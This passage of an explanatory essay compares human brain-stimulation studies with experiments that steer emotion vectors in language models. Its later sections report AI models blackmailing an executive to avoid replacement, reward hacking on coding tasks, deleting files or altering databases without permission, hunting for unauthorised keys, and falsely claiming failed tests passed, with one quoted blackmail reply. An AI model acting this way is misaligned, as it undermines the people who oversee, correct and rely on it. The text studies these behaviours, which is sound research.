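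The psychologist Jonathan Cohen told Yong that the reports fit his theory of the wider anterior cingulate, in which the region weighs the burden of controlled effort and sets how much effort to make. Foreboding would correspond to the burden and determination to the effort. Cohen urged caution, and a 2025 case report, *Switch-Off response to mid-cingulate cortex stimulation*, supports him. Stimulating the middle part of the cingulate repeatedly gave a patient strange sensations, stopped movement and reduced alertness, which is almost the opposite of a will to persevere. Small differences in electrode position or in patients' brains could explain the different results, but a doctor could not safely predict determination just from knowing which region was stimulated.

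### Remembered and invented scenes

Penfield's most famous results came from the temporal lobe. Stimulating it sometimes made patients hear or see scenes that seemed to come from their own past, which he called experiential responses. One woman said, "I think I heard a mother calling her little boy somewhere." She thought it had happened years before in her neighbourhood. Later in the operation, Penfield told her he was about to stimulate but did not, and she reported nothing.

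Patients usually knew where they were. A young South African was amazed to find himself laughing with his cousins on a farm while fully aware that he was in an operating room in Montreal. But one woman heard an orchestra play the same tune whenever Penfield stimulated a particular point. She could see the box that housed the stimulator and thought it was a gramophone that someone kept switching on.

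Penfield concluded that the brain keeps a record of past experience, which the electrode could replay. In 1963 he and Phanor Perot published a final survey, in which 40 of the 520 patients whose temporal lobes they had stimulated reported experiential responses. The repeated tune and the patients' feeling of familiarity seem to support his theory. But Penfield could rarely check whether a scene had taken place, and the current itself can produce a feeling of familiarity.

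George Mahl and colleagues, including Delgado, offered another explanation in 1964. They interviewed a woman while stimulating her temporal lobe, then compared the thoughts and images she reported with the conversation just before. Her reports often drew on what she had been talking or thinking about. Mahl's team suggested that the current had changed her state of mind, so that thoughts already under way became vivid and seemed to come from outside. On this view, the same current could produce a different scene after a different conversation, because the electrode doesn't select a recording.

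Mahl's explanation could also account for some of Penfield's repeated responses, because once a patient has heard a tune, it is on her mind when the surgeon stimulates the same point again. Researchers could test the two theories by changing the subject between stimulations and checking whether the scenes depended on the conversation or on the site stimulated. One patient's interviews can't settle that for everyone. Still, the result resembles the behaviour of steered models described earlier, where the prompt and the vector both affect the output, and it is a reason not to assume that an induced thought is stored at the place stimulated.

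*Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation* (Lai, Langevin and colleagues, 2020) describes two more recent cases, both combat veterans with severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). A month after surgery, the team tested the DBS electrodes in the men's amygdalae, a pair of structures important for emotion. Neither man had epilepsy, so unlike those of Penfield's patients, their brains were not already prone to such experiences during seizures. The team raised the voltage from 0 to 5 volts in 1-volt steps, usually holding each for at least a minute, and told the men the settings only if they reacted badly.

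The first man, aged 48, felt himself floating outside his old elementary school. "Are they probing my brain? What a trip," he said. At a higher voltage he felt himself hovering over the driveway of a former home and saw its big oak tree. Other scenes were new to him. A woman showed him her glossy ceramic animals and a kettle made to look like the planet Earth. He smelled fresh air and felt cool mist, and covering his eyes made the scenes clearer.

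He knew what was real throughout. When the doctor asked whether he could picture the hospital room, he said he could picture the doctor, the bed and himself. The team compares him to a spectator in virtual reality and calls the state "double consciousness", a term from the 19th-century neurologist John Hughlings Jackson. At 2 volts the man said the images just happened to him, but at 3 volts he said he could turn them off and focus if he wanted to.

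His new scenes are evidence against the idea that stimulation only replays memories. Lai and colleagues suggest that the amygdala belongs to a network involved in dreaming and creativity, but they present this as speculation, and it is based on only two patients. He invented a kettle he had never seen, which is good evidence that stimulation can trigger imagination, whichever network is involved.

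The second man's anger was much less detached. At 4 volts in the upper part of the right amygdala's basolateral nucleus, he felt anxious, his chest tightened and he wanted to punch something. At 5 volts he described how angry he was, and about 20 seconds later he slammed his fists into the bed. The feeling resembled his usual outbursts during PTSD flashbacks, so he had much less reason to look for an unusual cause than a man who suddenly feels himself floating over his childhood school.

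The effects began and ended with the current. In both men, pleasant feelings came mostly at 2 to 3 volts and unpleasant ones at 4 to 5. Stronger stimulation had intensified the same emotion in A.K., but in these men it could change the emotion. At one contact in the first man, 4 volts produced strong positive feelings and 5 volts produced fear. A steering vector might show the same reversal if its effect on later layers changes direction at high strength, so testing it at one strength would not be enough to label it.

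### Pleasure or only wanting

Penfield doubted that stimulation could produce joy, anger or sexual excitement. Delgado agreed about the surface of the brain but argued that electrodes deeper in the brain could produce pleasure. Some later cases support Delgado. In *Cingulum stimulation enhances positive affect and anxiolysis to facilitate awake craniotomy* (2019), stimulating a bundle of fibres beneath the cingulate cortex reliably made a patient with epilepsy feel good and less anxious, without sedation. Lai and colleagues' second patient described "a genuinely good feeling" and wanted to feel that way all the time.

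The dispute is about patients who could stimulate their own brains. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began putting electrodes deep in patients' brains in 1950. In 1963 he described two men who carried a stimulator with three buttons, each connected to a different site. One of them, who had narcolepsy, favoured a button for the septal region, near the middle of the brain. He said it felt as if he were building up to an orgasm, which never came. The other, who had epilepsy, most often pressed a button that gave him the frustrating sense of being about to recall a memory.

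Another patient, known as B-19, pressed his button as many as 1,500 times in three hours and protested when Heath's team took the device away. Heath described him as euphoric. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues reported on a woman with chronic pain whose thalamic electrode produced erotic sensations as well as relief. She stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her relatives to keep the device from her, then demanded it back.

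The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach have argued that these patients may have pressed because the electrodes made them want more stimulation, without their liking it much. Part of the evidence comes from rats. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein found that stimulating the hypothalamus made rats eat eagerly but did not increase the facial movements that normally accompany a pleasant taste. If anything, the rats showed more signs of disgust.

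The human cases only partly fit this account. It explains why the man kept choosing a button that frustrated him, and a woman who wanted someone to take her stimulator away doesn't seem to have been enjoying it. But she also used it for pain relief, and the narcoleptic man sometimes used his to stay awake, so patients may have had motives other than pleasure or wanting. B-19's euphoria suggests that he did feel pleasure, although the report of it comes from Heath, who had a theory about pleasure to defend. Some electrodes probably produced pleasure and others wanting, and we can't tell which from the number of presses.

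Heath also obtained his evidence unethically. He used stimulation to try to make a gay man, B-19, heterosexual, and as part of this he arranged for a prostitute to have sex with B-19 in the laboratory. Many of Heath's other patients had schizophrenia and were in a poor position to refuse an experiment run by the people treating them. Alan Baumeister, a historian and psychologist, reviewed the programme in 2000 and concluded that it lacked adequate scientific or clinical justification even by the standards of its time. Patients who cannot easily refuse may also say what the doctor hopes to hear, so their reports are weaker evidence.

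### Why patients own some effects and not others

The table sorts the cases by what patients said about the cause. Some don't fit neatly into one group. A.K., for example, regarded her amusement as her own and also offered an explanation for it.

| Patient | Effect of the current | Patient's account | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penfield's motor patients | Hand moves | The surgeon did it | Disowned |
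| Delgado's patient with the closed fist | Hand closes | Electricity overcame his will | Disowned |
| Lai and colleagues' first patient | Vivid scenes | Wondered if someone was probing his brain | Disowned |
| Parvizi's two patients | Foreboding and determination | Like facing a storm or a fight | Owned, with no cause invented |
| Bejjani's patient | Despair | Life was not worth living | Owned |
| A.K. | Amusement and laughter | The surgeons were funny | Owned and explained away |
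| Delgado's patient who turned | Searching movements | Slippers, a noise, restlessness | Owned and explained away |

The cases differ most clearly in whether the current produced a feeling or wish that could account for the behaviour. Patients noticed that they had not intended a movement when the current produced only the movement. But when it made them feel amusement or despair, the laughing or crying that followed seemed normal to them because it matched how they felt. Delgado's turning patient fits this second group only if the current also produced a wish to look around, which Delgado could not establish. Experiments on intention can test this more directly because they control what people mean to do before the interference begins.

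Patients also seem more likely to mistake the cause of an induced experience when an ordinary explanation is available. A.K. had people to laugh at, and Penfield's patient with the orchestra could see what looked like a gramophone. But the man who felt he was hovering over a driveway he hadn't thought about in 30 years had nothing in the hospital room to explain it. Knowing that doctors were studying their brains, as all of these patients did, was not enough to prevent mistakes. They usually didn't know when the current was on.

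If language models are similar, they should be less likely to report a steering vector as foreign when its effect suits the conversation. A vector for sadness would be easier to miss in a conversation about a funeral than in one about train times. The patient reports can only suggest this prediction. A model has no wish to lift its hand that researchers could compare with the movement, but they could compare its output with earlier text in which it stated what it was going to do.

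### Rates, suggestion and missing cases

A.K.'s surgeons tested 85 sites and found laughter in one small area, a result published in *Nature*. Surgeons who stimulate the same area in another patient and see no effect are unlikely to write a paper about it, so we can't use published cases to estimate how often current in a given place produces a given feeling. We also can't estimate how often patients attribute the feeling to something other than the stimulation. Patients who answered "you must have switched it on" make less interesting reports, and journals may have published few of them.

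Suggestion is a smaller problem where the doctors ran sham trials, as Bejjani's and Parvizi's teams did, but it is not negligible. Fox and Parvizi found that patients reported an effect on 11 of 159 sham trials (6.9%), though three-quarters of the patients never did. A single report without sham trials, such as Delgado's, could be a false report of this kind. Six similar reports are less likely to all be false, unless the patient had learned what the doctor expected.

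Large surveys now handle these problems by applying the same fixed rules to every site. *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization* covers 660 sites in 63 people and excludes reports that came during a seizure or an afterdischarge, or that the team could not reproduce. Many of the older cases give too little information to apply the same rules.

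## Systematic mapping with sham trials: how often stimulation changes experience

To measure how often stimulation changes experience, researchers have to count the sites where nothing happens as well as those with striking effects. Most surveys that do this come from Stanford, where Parvizi has mapped the brains of epilepsy patients before surgery for about 18 years. *How intracranial brain stimulation affects conscious experience*, a first-hand account of one survey, explains that his laboratory had stimulated a large network of regions without patients noticing anything. The team then went through all his records and counted the stimulations that had no effect along with those that did.

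### How a mapping session works

In the survey reported in *Intrinsic network architecture predicts the effects elicited by intracranial electrical stimulation* (Fox, Baek and colleagues, 2020), the current passed between neighbouring contacts at 50 pulses a second, usually at 2 to 10 milliamperes, while the patient rested. If the patient noticed nothing, Parvizi raised the current towards the safe limit before calling the site silent. After each trial he asked an open question such as "Did you notice anything?"

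Because current flows between two contacts, tissue near either one could be responsible for an effect. When contacts B and C together produced a sensation but A and B did not, the team cautiously counted only C as responsive.

On sham trials, the doctor still adjusted the stimulator, pressed the same buttons and asked the same question. *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping* (Parvizi, Quabs and colleagues, 2026) describes the most careful version of this procedure. The patient faced a camera with no investigators in view, and so could not pick up clues from their faces. Staff chose the settings silently and used a function built into the stimulator to mix in trials at 0 milliamperes.

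Patients in the 2020 survey reported an effect on 11 of 116 sham trials (9.5%), similar to the 6.9% that Fox and Parvizi found. One patient made five of the 11 false reports. The team also repeated real stimulation where they could, and accepted an effect only if it happened again. If false reports occurred independently on 9.5% of trials, two in a row would occur less than 1% of the time (0.095 × 0.095 ≈ 0.009). But one suggestible patient could easily make the same mistake twice, and the doctors did not always have time to repeat the stimulation.

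The team excluded responses that came with a seizure or afterdischarges, and any site in tissue that turned out to be diseased. The two surveys from 2026 also required the effect to grow as the current increased.

Parvizi and colleagues argue that their results should also apply to people without epilepsy, because most of the tissue they stimulated looked normal on scans and lay outside the area where seizures began. That seems reasonable, though nobody can check it by putting electrodes in healthy volunteers. Where the surgeons chose to look for seizures affects the overall rates more, because it determines how many electrodes were in responsive areas.

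### Most sites are silent

Fox and colleagues studied stimulation at 1,537 sites in 67 patients. At 573 of them (37%), stimulation had an effect that the patient could report or the doctor could see. The rate depended heavily on the site's network, a set of regions whose activity rises and falls together while a person rests.

| Network | Main role | Sites | Responsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somatomotor | Touch and movement | 291 | 55% |
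| Visual | Sight | 182 | 52% |
| Salience | Detecting what matters | 210 | 50% |
| Dorsal attention | Directing attention | 71 | 39% |
| Frontoparietal | Controlling demanding tasks | 169 | 32% |
| Limbic | Emotion and motivation | 195 | 24% |
| Default | Memory and mind-wandering | 419 | 21% |

Stimulating the sensory and motor networks mostly produced simple, similar effects. In the visual network, 87% of effects were visual, such as flickers or a blue and silver star, and in the somatomotor network, 89% were movements or bodily sensations. Stimulating association areas, which combine many kinds of information, produced effects less often, but these were more varied and included emotions and memories.

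Weak current does not explain the silent sites. The highest current doctors tried at those sites averaged 6.5 milliamperes, while the current that produced an effect at other sites averaged 4.7.

Fox and colleagues suggest two other reasons. Neurons in association areas respond to complicated combinations and, unlike those in sensory areas, are not tuned similarly to their neighbours, so driving half a million of them at once probably produces no meaningful pattern. Association areas also contain many hubs, and work by Khambhati and colleagues suggests that current applied to a hub weakens quickly as it spreads through long-distance connections. Fox and colleagues consider the question open.

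If the first reason is right, stimulating association areas fails to change experience because the current can't reproduce the right pattern across many cells. A steering vector doesn't have this difficulty, so the failure is little evidence about steering a model towards an abstract concept.

Patients may also have missed some effects. A change in an association area could be too vague to describe, or could feel like an ordinary passing thought. Fox and colleagues reply that patients often describe strange experiences in detail and seldom report anything on sham trials. The sham result does little to answer this concern, because sham trials measure false reports rather than missed effects. A patient who mentioned only unmistakable changes would report nothing on sham trials, but would also leave out every subtle effect. The same problem can arise in tests of whether models detect injected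 concepts.

### Feelings from the cingulate and the insula

The 2026 surveys covered in more detail the regions that researchers associate with emotion and awareness of the body. In *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization*, patients reported an effect at about 36% of the sites in the cingulate cortex and the precuneus, which lies behind it. Stimulation produced sensations or movements in a specific part of the body at 16% of sites. At another 13%, it produced what the team calls complex experiences, such as floating in space, feeling detached from oneself, or the mixture of foreboding and determination that Parvizi's two patients described. The remaining effects were mainly dizziness, spinning and loss of focus. In one part of the left cingulate, towards the front, 71% of sites were responsive, compared with only 6% at the back of the right cingulate.

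The insula is a region of cortex inside a deep fold at the side of the brain. Parvizi and colleagues stimulated 342 pairs of electrode contacts there in 50 people, and 51% of the pairs produced a response. The rate was 67% in the back of the insula and 32% in the front. Tingling, numbness or pressure was the most common response (67 pairs), followed by pain or heat (56), sensations inside the body such as nausea or a wave of energy (33), emotion (11), and taste or smell (7).

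Stimulation therefore produced emotion at only 3% of pairs, in five people, and the emotion was mostly anxiety. All of these pairs were in the front of the insula. Stimulating the back of the insula could cause pain, but nobody reported anxiety from it, even when the pain was clearly unpleasant.

These surveys agree well with the one from 2020, but they are not three independent confirmations, because Parvizi worked on all of them and some patients probably appear in more than one.

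### Predicting what a patient will feel

How often stimulation causes a particular sensation depends on which part of the brain is stimulated. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* (Bergeron, Obaid and colleagues, 2021) describes a survey by Mazzola and colleagues of 4,160 stimulations across the cortex in 164 patients. Only 60 stimulations (1.4%) caused bodily pain, and the painful sites clustered in the upper back part of the insula and a nearby area that processes touch. In the Stanford survey of the insula alone, 16% of electrode pairs produced pain or heat.

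Knowing the general area being stimulated only partly helps a doctor predict the kind of effect. In the 2020 survey, guessing the category of effect from which of the seven networks a site belonged to led to about 31% fewer mistakes than always guessing the most common category. Prediction is limited because neighbouring sites can produce different effects. Within the same part of the insula, some sites produced pain, others warmth, others both, and others only touch-like sensations.

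The cingulate team compared responsive sites with unresponsive sites within 5 millimetres of them in the same person. The responsive sites had stronger electrical connections to the back of the insula, which the team measured by sending single pulses into one area and recording in the other. A doctor who measured these connections first might be able to predict where a patient would feel stimulation, though the team has not tested this on new patients.

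The effect of stimulation depends on the settings as well as the site. Bergeron and colleagues cite an experiment on six people in which ten minutes of stimulation in the insula at 150 pulses a second raised the threshold at which heat became painful. Slower stimulation at the back of the insula can cause pain.

Emotional effects are especially hard to predict. In *Electrical stimulation studies of emotion*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett points out that stimulating the same region in different people has varied effects, many of them not emotional, and that stimulating regions not known for emotion sometimes produces it. The insula results partly support this. Stimulating the front of the insula produced anxiety in only five of the 43 people tested there, but stimulating the back never did, so location did narrow the possibilities.

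Researchers can predict the effect of stimulation very well when they first find out what a site does in that particular person. *Illusions of Visual Motion Elicited by Electrical Stimulation of Human MT Complex* reports on three patients who were scanned while they watched moving and still patterns, to locate the area that responded to motion. Two of the patients had electrodes directly over this area, and stimulation there made them see motion on 24 of 26 trials. When only one of the two contacts overlapped the area, they saw motion on 7 of 18 trials, all at the highest currents tested. More than 100 trials of stimulation elsewhere produced no illusory motion, and neither did the six sham trials. The third patient's electrodes lay just outside the area, and that patient saw no motion.

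Three patients and one simple sensation are too little evidence for a general rule, but the result suggests that some of the unpredictability in larger surveys comes from not knowing exactly what the electrode is next to. Researchers who steer models have an advantage because they can record a model's activations on as many examples as they like before choosing a vector.

### Stronger current, stronger feeling

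In *Intensity of affective experience is modulated by magnitude of intracranial electrical stimulation*, Yih, Beam and colleagues (2019) studied 140 electrodes in the insula, the front of the cingulate, and the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes, in 18 patients. Patients reported what the team calls an affective experience at 65 of the electrodes, and stronger current made it more intense in all three regions. Most of the experiences were unpleasant, particularly those from the cingulate.

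The team counted every smell, taste and sensation inside the body as "affective", whether or not the patient also felt an emotion. They worked from old clinical records, in which doctors had varied the settings for medical reasons, and only 11 patients received sham trials. If patients expected each trial to be stronger than the last, that expectation could have affected their reports. The finding is plausible, and A.K.'s progress from smiling to loud laughter fits it, but it needs a test in which doctors vary the current in random order.

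The 2026 surveys can't provide that confirmation, because they included only effects that grew with the current. This rule might have excluded responses like those of the two veterans Lai and colleagues studied, whose feelings could turn from pleasant to unpleasant at higher voltages. The surveys may therefore make the relation between current and feeling look simpler than it is.

A stronger current doesn't always change what the experience is like, either. In the two patients who saw motion, the illusion had the same character at every current that produced it.

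### Noticing a distorted face or scene

Patients can usually tell that something is wrong when stimulation distorts what they see. In the survey by Fox and colleagues, one patient told the examiner, "You just turned into somebody else. Your face metamorphosed." The patient added that the examiner's nose had sagged and gone to the left. Another said the television screen looked as if it were vibrating.

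The two patients in *Illusions of Visual Motion* also described their illusions without prompting. One saw the whole scene jump to the left. The other looked at the experimenter's face and said its top right corner was vibrating. When he closed his eyes and imagined an object he had just seen, the imagined object vibrated too, but not on sham trials.

These reports don't show whether the patients attributed the change to the current, but they clearly noticed that something was abnormal. They had good reason to, because the face had looked normal a moment before and a real nose doesn't suddenly sag. A.K. had no such reason to doubt her amusement, because people can be funny. The distortion seems to have stood out because it conflicted with something the patients already knew, just as the motor patients knew they had not meant to move.

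One of Fox and colleagues' patients felt an urge to squeeze the fingers, but said that they "just closed by themselves". The case reports suggest that people feel a movement is their own if the current also gives them a matching wish, but for this patient a matching urge was evidently not enough. Perhaps the urge felt foreign, or the fingers closed before the patient had decided to act on it.

### Effects that patients do not report

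Researchers have long associated the amygdala with fear, so it is a good place to look for a gap between bodily responses and feelings. In *Human amygdala stimulation effects on emotion physiology and emotional experience* (2018), Inman, Bijanki and colleagues measured patients' heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. As they increased the current, skin conductance went up and heart rate went down, but patients seldom reported an emotion. According to Emory Health Sciences, only two of the nine patients noticed the stimulation.

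One of the two said it was like being about to get attacked by a dog, but he also called it fun. He explained that he could feel the bodily signs of fear while knowing there was no threat. His heart sped up, whereas in the group as a whole stronger current slowed the heart. The unreported responses in the other patients may therefore not have been a weak version of his fear.

*Integrative roles of human amygdala subdivisions* reports different results. In a relatively large group of patients, stimulating the amygdala on either side of the brain could produce several pleasant and unpleasant emotions, as well as bodily and sensory effects. Differences in current or in the exact site might explain the disagreement, and Inman and colleagues limit their own conclusion to the currents they used. Stimulating the amygdala can evidently produce emotions, but a change in sweating or heart rate doesn't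 prove that the patient felt one.

Stimulation can also affect performance without the patient noticing. Inman Lab (2022) reported that stimulating the amygdala improved memory in 37 epilepsy patients. The patients were unaware of the current and felt no emotion from it. They could not have reported the improvement, which showed up only in a memory test.

A region can also have a normal function even if stimulating it produces no report. Parvizi and colleagues got no report from 87% of the contacts they stimulated at the front tip of the insula. Yet recordings from the same area showed a strong increase in activity when participants had to respond differently to a rare picture. The surveys tested people at rest, so they could easily have missed an effect on a task like this one.

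The memory result is the most useful of these findings for steering. It suggests that a vector might change a model's answers without the model reporting anything unusual, so researchers need to test the model's performance as well as collect its self-reports.

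## Experiments that steer emotion representations in language models

Surgeons can't choose which emotion an electrode will produce, and it usually produces none. Researchers who steer a model can choose the emotion first, if they can find a direction for it in the model's activations. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for 171 such directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. Most later work on steering emotions either copies their method or disputes their conclusions.

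### Finding the emotion vectors

The team started with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "brooding" and "desperate". For each emotion, Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 paragraph-long stories, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character felt that emotion. The team then ran the stories through the model and averaged the residual stream over each one, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for an emotion was the average for its stories minus the average across all the emotions.

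These vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the team ran neutral transcripts through the model, found the directions along which its activations varied most, and removed those directions from every emotion vector. In the earlier three-number example, the cheerfulness vector was (2, −1, 0). If the activations for neutral transcripts differed mainly in the second number, this step would leave (2, 0, 0). The main findings also held without this correction.

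To test whether vectors built from stories detect more than emotional wording, the team wrote prompts that differed only in one number, such as how many milligrams of Tylenol a user had taken for back pain. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" vector grew more active and the "calm" vector less active. The wording was otherwise identical, so the model must have been responding to what the dose meant.

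The vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage, whether or not it is Claude's. At the end of a user's message, they mostly reflect the user's emotion. Just before the reply begins, they predict its emotional tone (r = 0.87). Sofroniew and colleagues found no activity that continuously represents how Claude "feels" throughout a conversation, although the model can use attention to retrieve emotions it represented earlier.

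### Shifting what the model prefers

To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the team drew up 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They asked the model to choose between every pair, in both orders, and turned its choices into Elo scores. Elo is a rating system from chess in which the gap between two scores predicts who will win. On the usual scale, an activity whose score is D points higher than its rival's wins with probability

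P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

An Elo gap is therefore the log-odds of winning, expressed in different units. Being trusted scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and the fraud scored 583.

Before steering, activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (r = 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score low (r = −0.74). The team then steered the model with each of 35 emotion vectors while it read half of the activities, and left the other half unsteered. They added each vector across several middle layers at a strength of 0.5, meaning it was half as long as a typical activation. "Blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. If two activities had the same score before steering, the steered one would win about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

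Across the 35 emotions, the size of the steering effect closely followed the original correlation (r = 0.85). This is good evidence that the vectors help cause the preferences. But a 303-point shift is small compared with the 1,882-point gap between being trusted and committing fraud, so it would not normally reverse a strong preference.

The result also doesn't show that "blissful" put the model in a better mood. The team added the vector to the words describing an activity, so the model may have just treated that activity as more pleasant. Similarly, A.K., the girl who laughed during stimulation, found the surgeons funny. But she also said that she felt merry, and the preference test has no equivalent of that report.

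### Blackmail and cheating

In the blackmail test, Claude plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study. The released version rarely does so. Jeong's *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) notes that steering with "desperate" raised the rate from 22% to 72%, and steering with "calm" reduced it to zero.

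Other emotions had less regular effects. A moderate amount of "angry" increased blackmail, but a large amount led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which left it with no leverage. The blackmail rate fell, but the behaviour was no better. Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail, perhaps because it removed some hesitation. One reply read "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." when the team subtracted "calm".

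The second test concerned reward hacking, in which a model cheats to satisfy the letter of a task. Claude received programming tasks with requirements it couldn't honestly meet, such as too short a time limit. Without steering, the "desperate" vector became more active after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the cheat had passed the tests. Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it.

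Anthropic also found that adding "desperate" and subtracting "calm" increased cheating by about the same amount. Subtracting "calm" led to outbursts in capitals and explicit questions in the text about whether the model was supposed to cheat. When "desperate" was added, the model's reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical, with no sign of emotion, so a reader looking for distress would have missed the cause of the cheating. The closest human result is from the amygdala study, where current changed patients' sweating and heart rate but seldom produced an emotion they could report.

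### Replications on open models

Other researchers have repeated the blackmail test on versions of Gemma, Google's family of openly available models. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* covers a 12-billion-parameter version. *Gemotions* covers a 31-billion-parameter version and rebuilds all 171 vectors for it.

| Model | Steered towards calm | Unsteered | Steered towards desperation |
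|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, early version | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13% | 67% | 80% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 82% | 86% | 89% |

Results from the smaller Gemma model support the finding about calm. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* used only 15 to 20 runs per condition, so the rise in blackmail from 67% to 80% could easily be chance, but chance is a much less plausible explanation for the fall to 13% with calm. All the replies in the calm condition were coherent. At twice the strength, calm eliminated blackmail and left 73% of replies coherent, while desperation left only 7% coherent and four random vectors of the same length turned every reply into nonsense. A blackmail rate of zero means little unless someone has checked that the replies are coherent, because a model that writes nonsense can't blackmail anyone.

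Steering had little effect on the larger model, even though *Gemotions* found much the same arrangement of emotions in it as in Claude, with pleasant and unpleasant ones at opposite ends of the main axis. With 100 trials per condition, even the gap between the lowest rate (82%) and the highest (91%, from subtracting calm) could be chance. *Gemotions* notes that the high starting rate left little room for an increase, but adding calm also lowered the rate only slightly. The steering may have been too weak, since the project used a coefficient of 0.05 at a single layer.

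Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) report the best replication for reward hacking in *Breaking Bad*. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a programming task with contradictory tests and told it not to edit the tests. Without steering, the model cheated in 97% of runs. Subtracting a desperation vector a quarter as long as a typical activation lowered this rate to 64%. Subtracting nostalgia lowered it only to 83%, and a random vector made no difference. On another task, adding desperation raised the cheating rate from 41% to 83%.

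Jeong worked with much smaller models, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Steering shifted the emotional tone as intended in 37 of 40 comparisons, according to a separate program that classifies emotions in text. But Anthropic's way of extracting vectors worked poorly. None of the small models had vectors pointing in roughly opposite directions for opposite emotions such as joy and sadness, as Claude did. Some models began repeating themselves or writing gibberish as steering strength increased, and Qwen inserted Chinese words with a matching emotion into English text.

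How soon a model breaks down depends on the emotion it is steered towards. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering towards joy left the text fluent, while steering towards anger produced garbled profanity. Steering Gemma 3 12B towards desperation also did more damage than steering it towards calm. A researcher who compares two emotions at the same steering strength may therefore be comparing a working model with a broken one.

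### Calm that makes a model careless

Calm seems to improve behaviour in the experiments described so far, but the results for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, are less reassuring. They appear in the model's April 2026 system card, Anthropic's published report on its abilities and risks. Anthropic took real transcripts in which an earlier version of the model did something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or changing a live database. It cut each transcript off just before the destructive step and had the model continue from there, with and without steering.

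Steering with vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model think less before acting and take more destructive actions. Vectors for "frustration" and "paranoia" had the opposite effect, as did vectors for character traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious". Unsteered transcripts showed the same pattern: positive emotion vectors were more active, and negative ones less active, before a destructive action than before the model stopped to think.

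Anthropic found this somewhat unexpected and suggests it resembles human rumination, in which people in a low mood may dwell on things and feel less able to act. The effect of subtracting "nervous" in the blackmail test fits this explanation. "Calm" and "peaceful" are close in meaning, so the same steering could plausibly prevent blackmail in one setting and lead to deleted files in another. Nobody has shown this in a single model, because the blackmail results come from Sonnet 4.5.

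Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, involves a similar trade-off. *The geometry of yes* notes that the Sonnet study linked sycophancy to positive vectors such as "loving" and "happy", and that suppressing those vectors made the model harsher.

The system card also describes an effect that reverses at higher strength, as the feelings of the two veterans in Lai and colleagues' study did. Anthropic steered with a feature for "unsafe and risky code" in a transcript where the model was searching for passwords and keys it was not authorised to use. Strongly increasing the feature made the model refuse to continue. In some other settings, a moderate increase made misbehaviour more likely and a larger one led to refusals. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature carries both the idea of the act and a sense that it is bad, and that the sense that it is bad has the stronger effect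 at high strength.

### Emotions or situations

A vector derived from stories about desperate characters may represent a situation in which nothing has worked, rather than desperation itself, because desperate characters have usually run out of options. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that this would better explain the results in the system card. On this account, a model with no way forward resorts to extreme measures, and one with a clear path acts decisively, whether or not the action is wise. The emotion vectors would respond to these situations because people describe them in emotional language.

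Peiris's stronger evidence is that "paranoia", an emotional state, and "perfectionist", a personality trait, both made the model more careful, which is easy to explain if both suggest a situation that calls for care. Two other examples are weaker evidence against interpreting the vectors as emotions. The vectors for hope and satisfaction rose as the model presented an incorrect proof, when it had achieved nothing, but people are often pleased with proofs that turn out to be wrong. The model also stayed composed while cheating under "desperate", but a desperate person can be methodical.

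*Breaking Bad* provides a more direct test, though it was not designed to settle this dispute. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues built a vector from stories in which everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, went badly or well. They told the model writing the stories to avoid emotional words. Subtracting this vector from Qwen's activations reduced cheating from 97% to 39%, a bigger drop than the desperation vector gave, which favours Peiris. They then split the vector into a part that overlapped with 53 emotion directions and a remainder, and steered with each at the same strength. The emotional part reduced cheating to 33%, and the remainder only to 70%. A separate vector for impossible tasks reduced it to 80%.

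This suggests that emotion-like content accounts for much of the effect. Peiris could reply that the 53 emotion directions themselves partly represent situations, and splitting along those directions would not answer that objection. Peiris proposes a different check, using episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it had done. Anthropic analysed those episodes with learned features but did not report emotion readings for them. If the emotion vectors were inactive while features for concealment were active, monitoring a model's emotions would miss some of its most worrying behaviour.

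Strong steering also shows that emotion and situation are closely tied. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues doubled the steering strength, Qwen stopped cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly said that a test had passed, even just after reading that it had failed. Its replies gave no sign that anything was going badly, so it had no reason to cheat. Even the moderate steering strengths were about ten times as large as the natural rise along this direction before a cheat, so it is doubtful that the direction explains most cheating in ordinary use.

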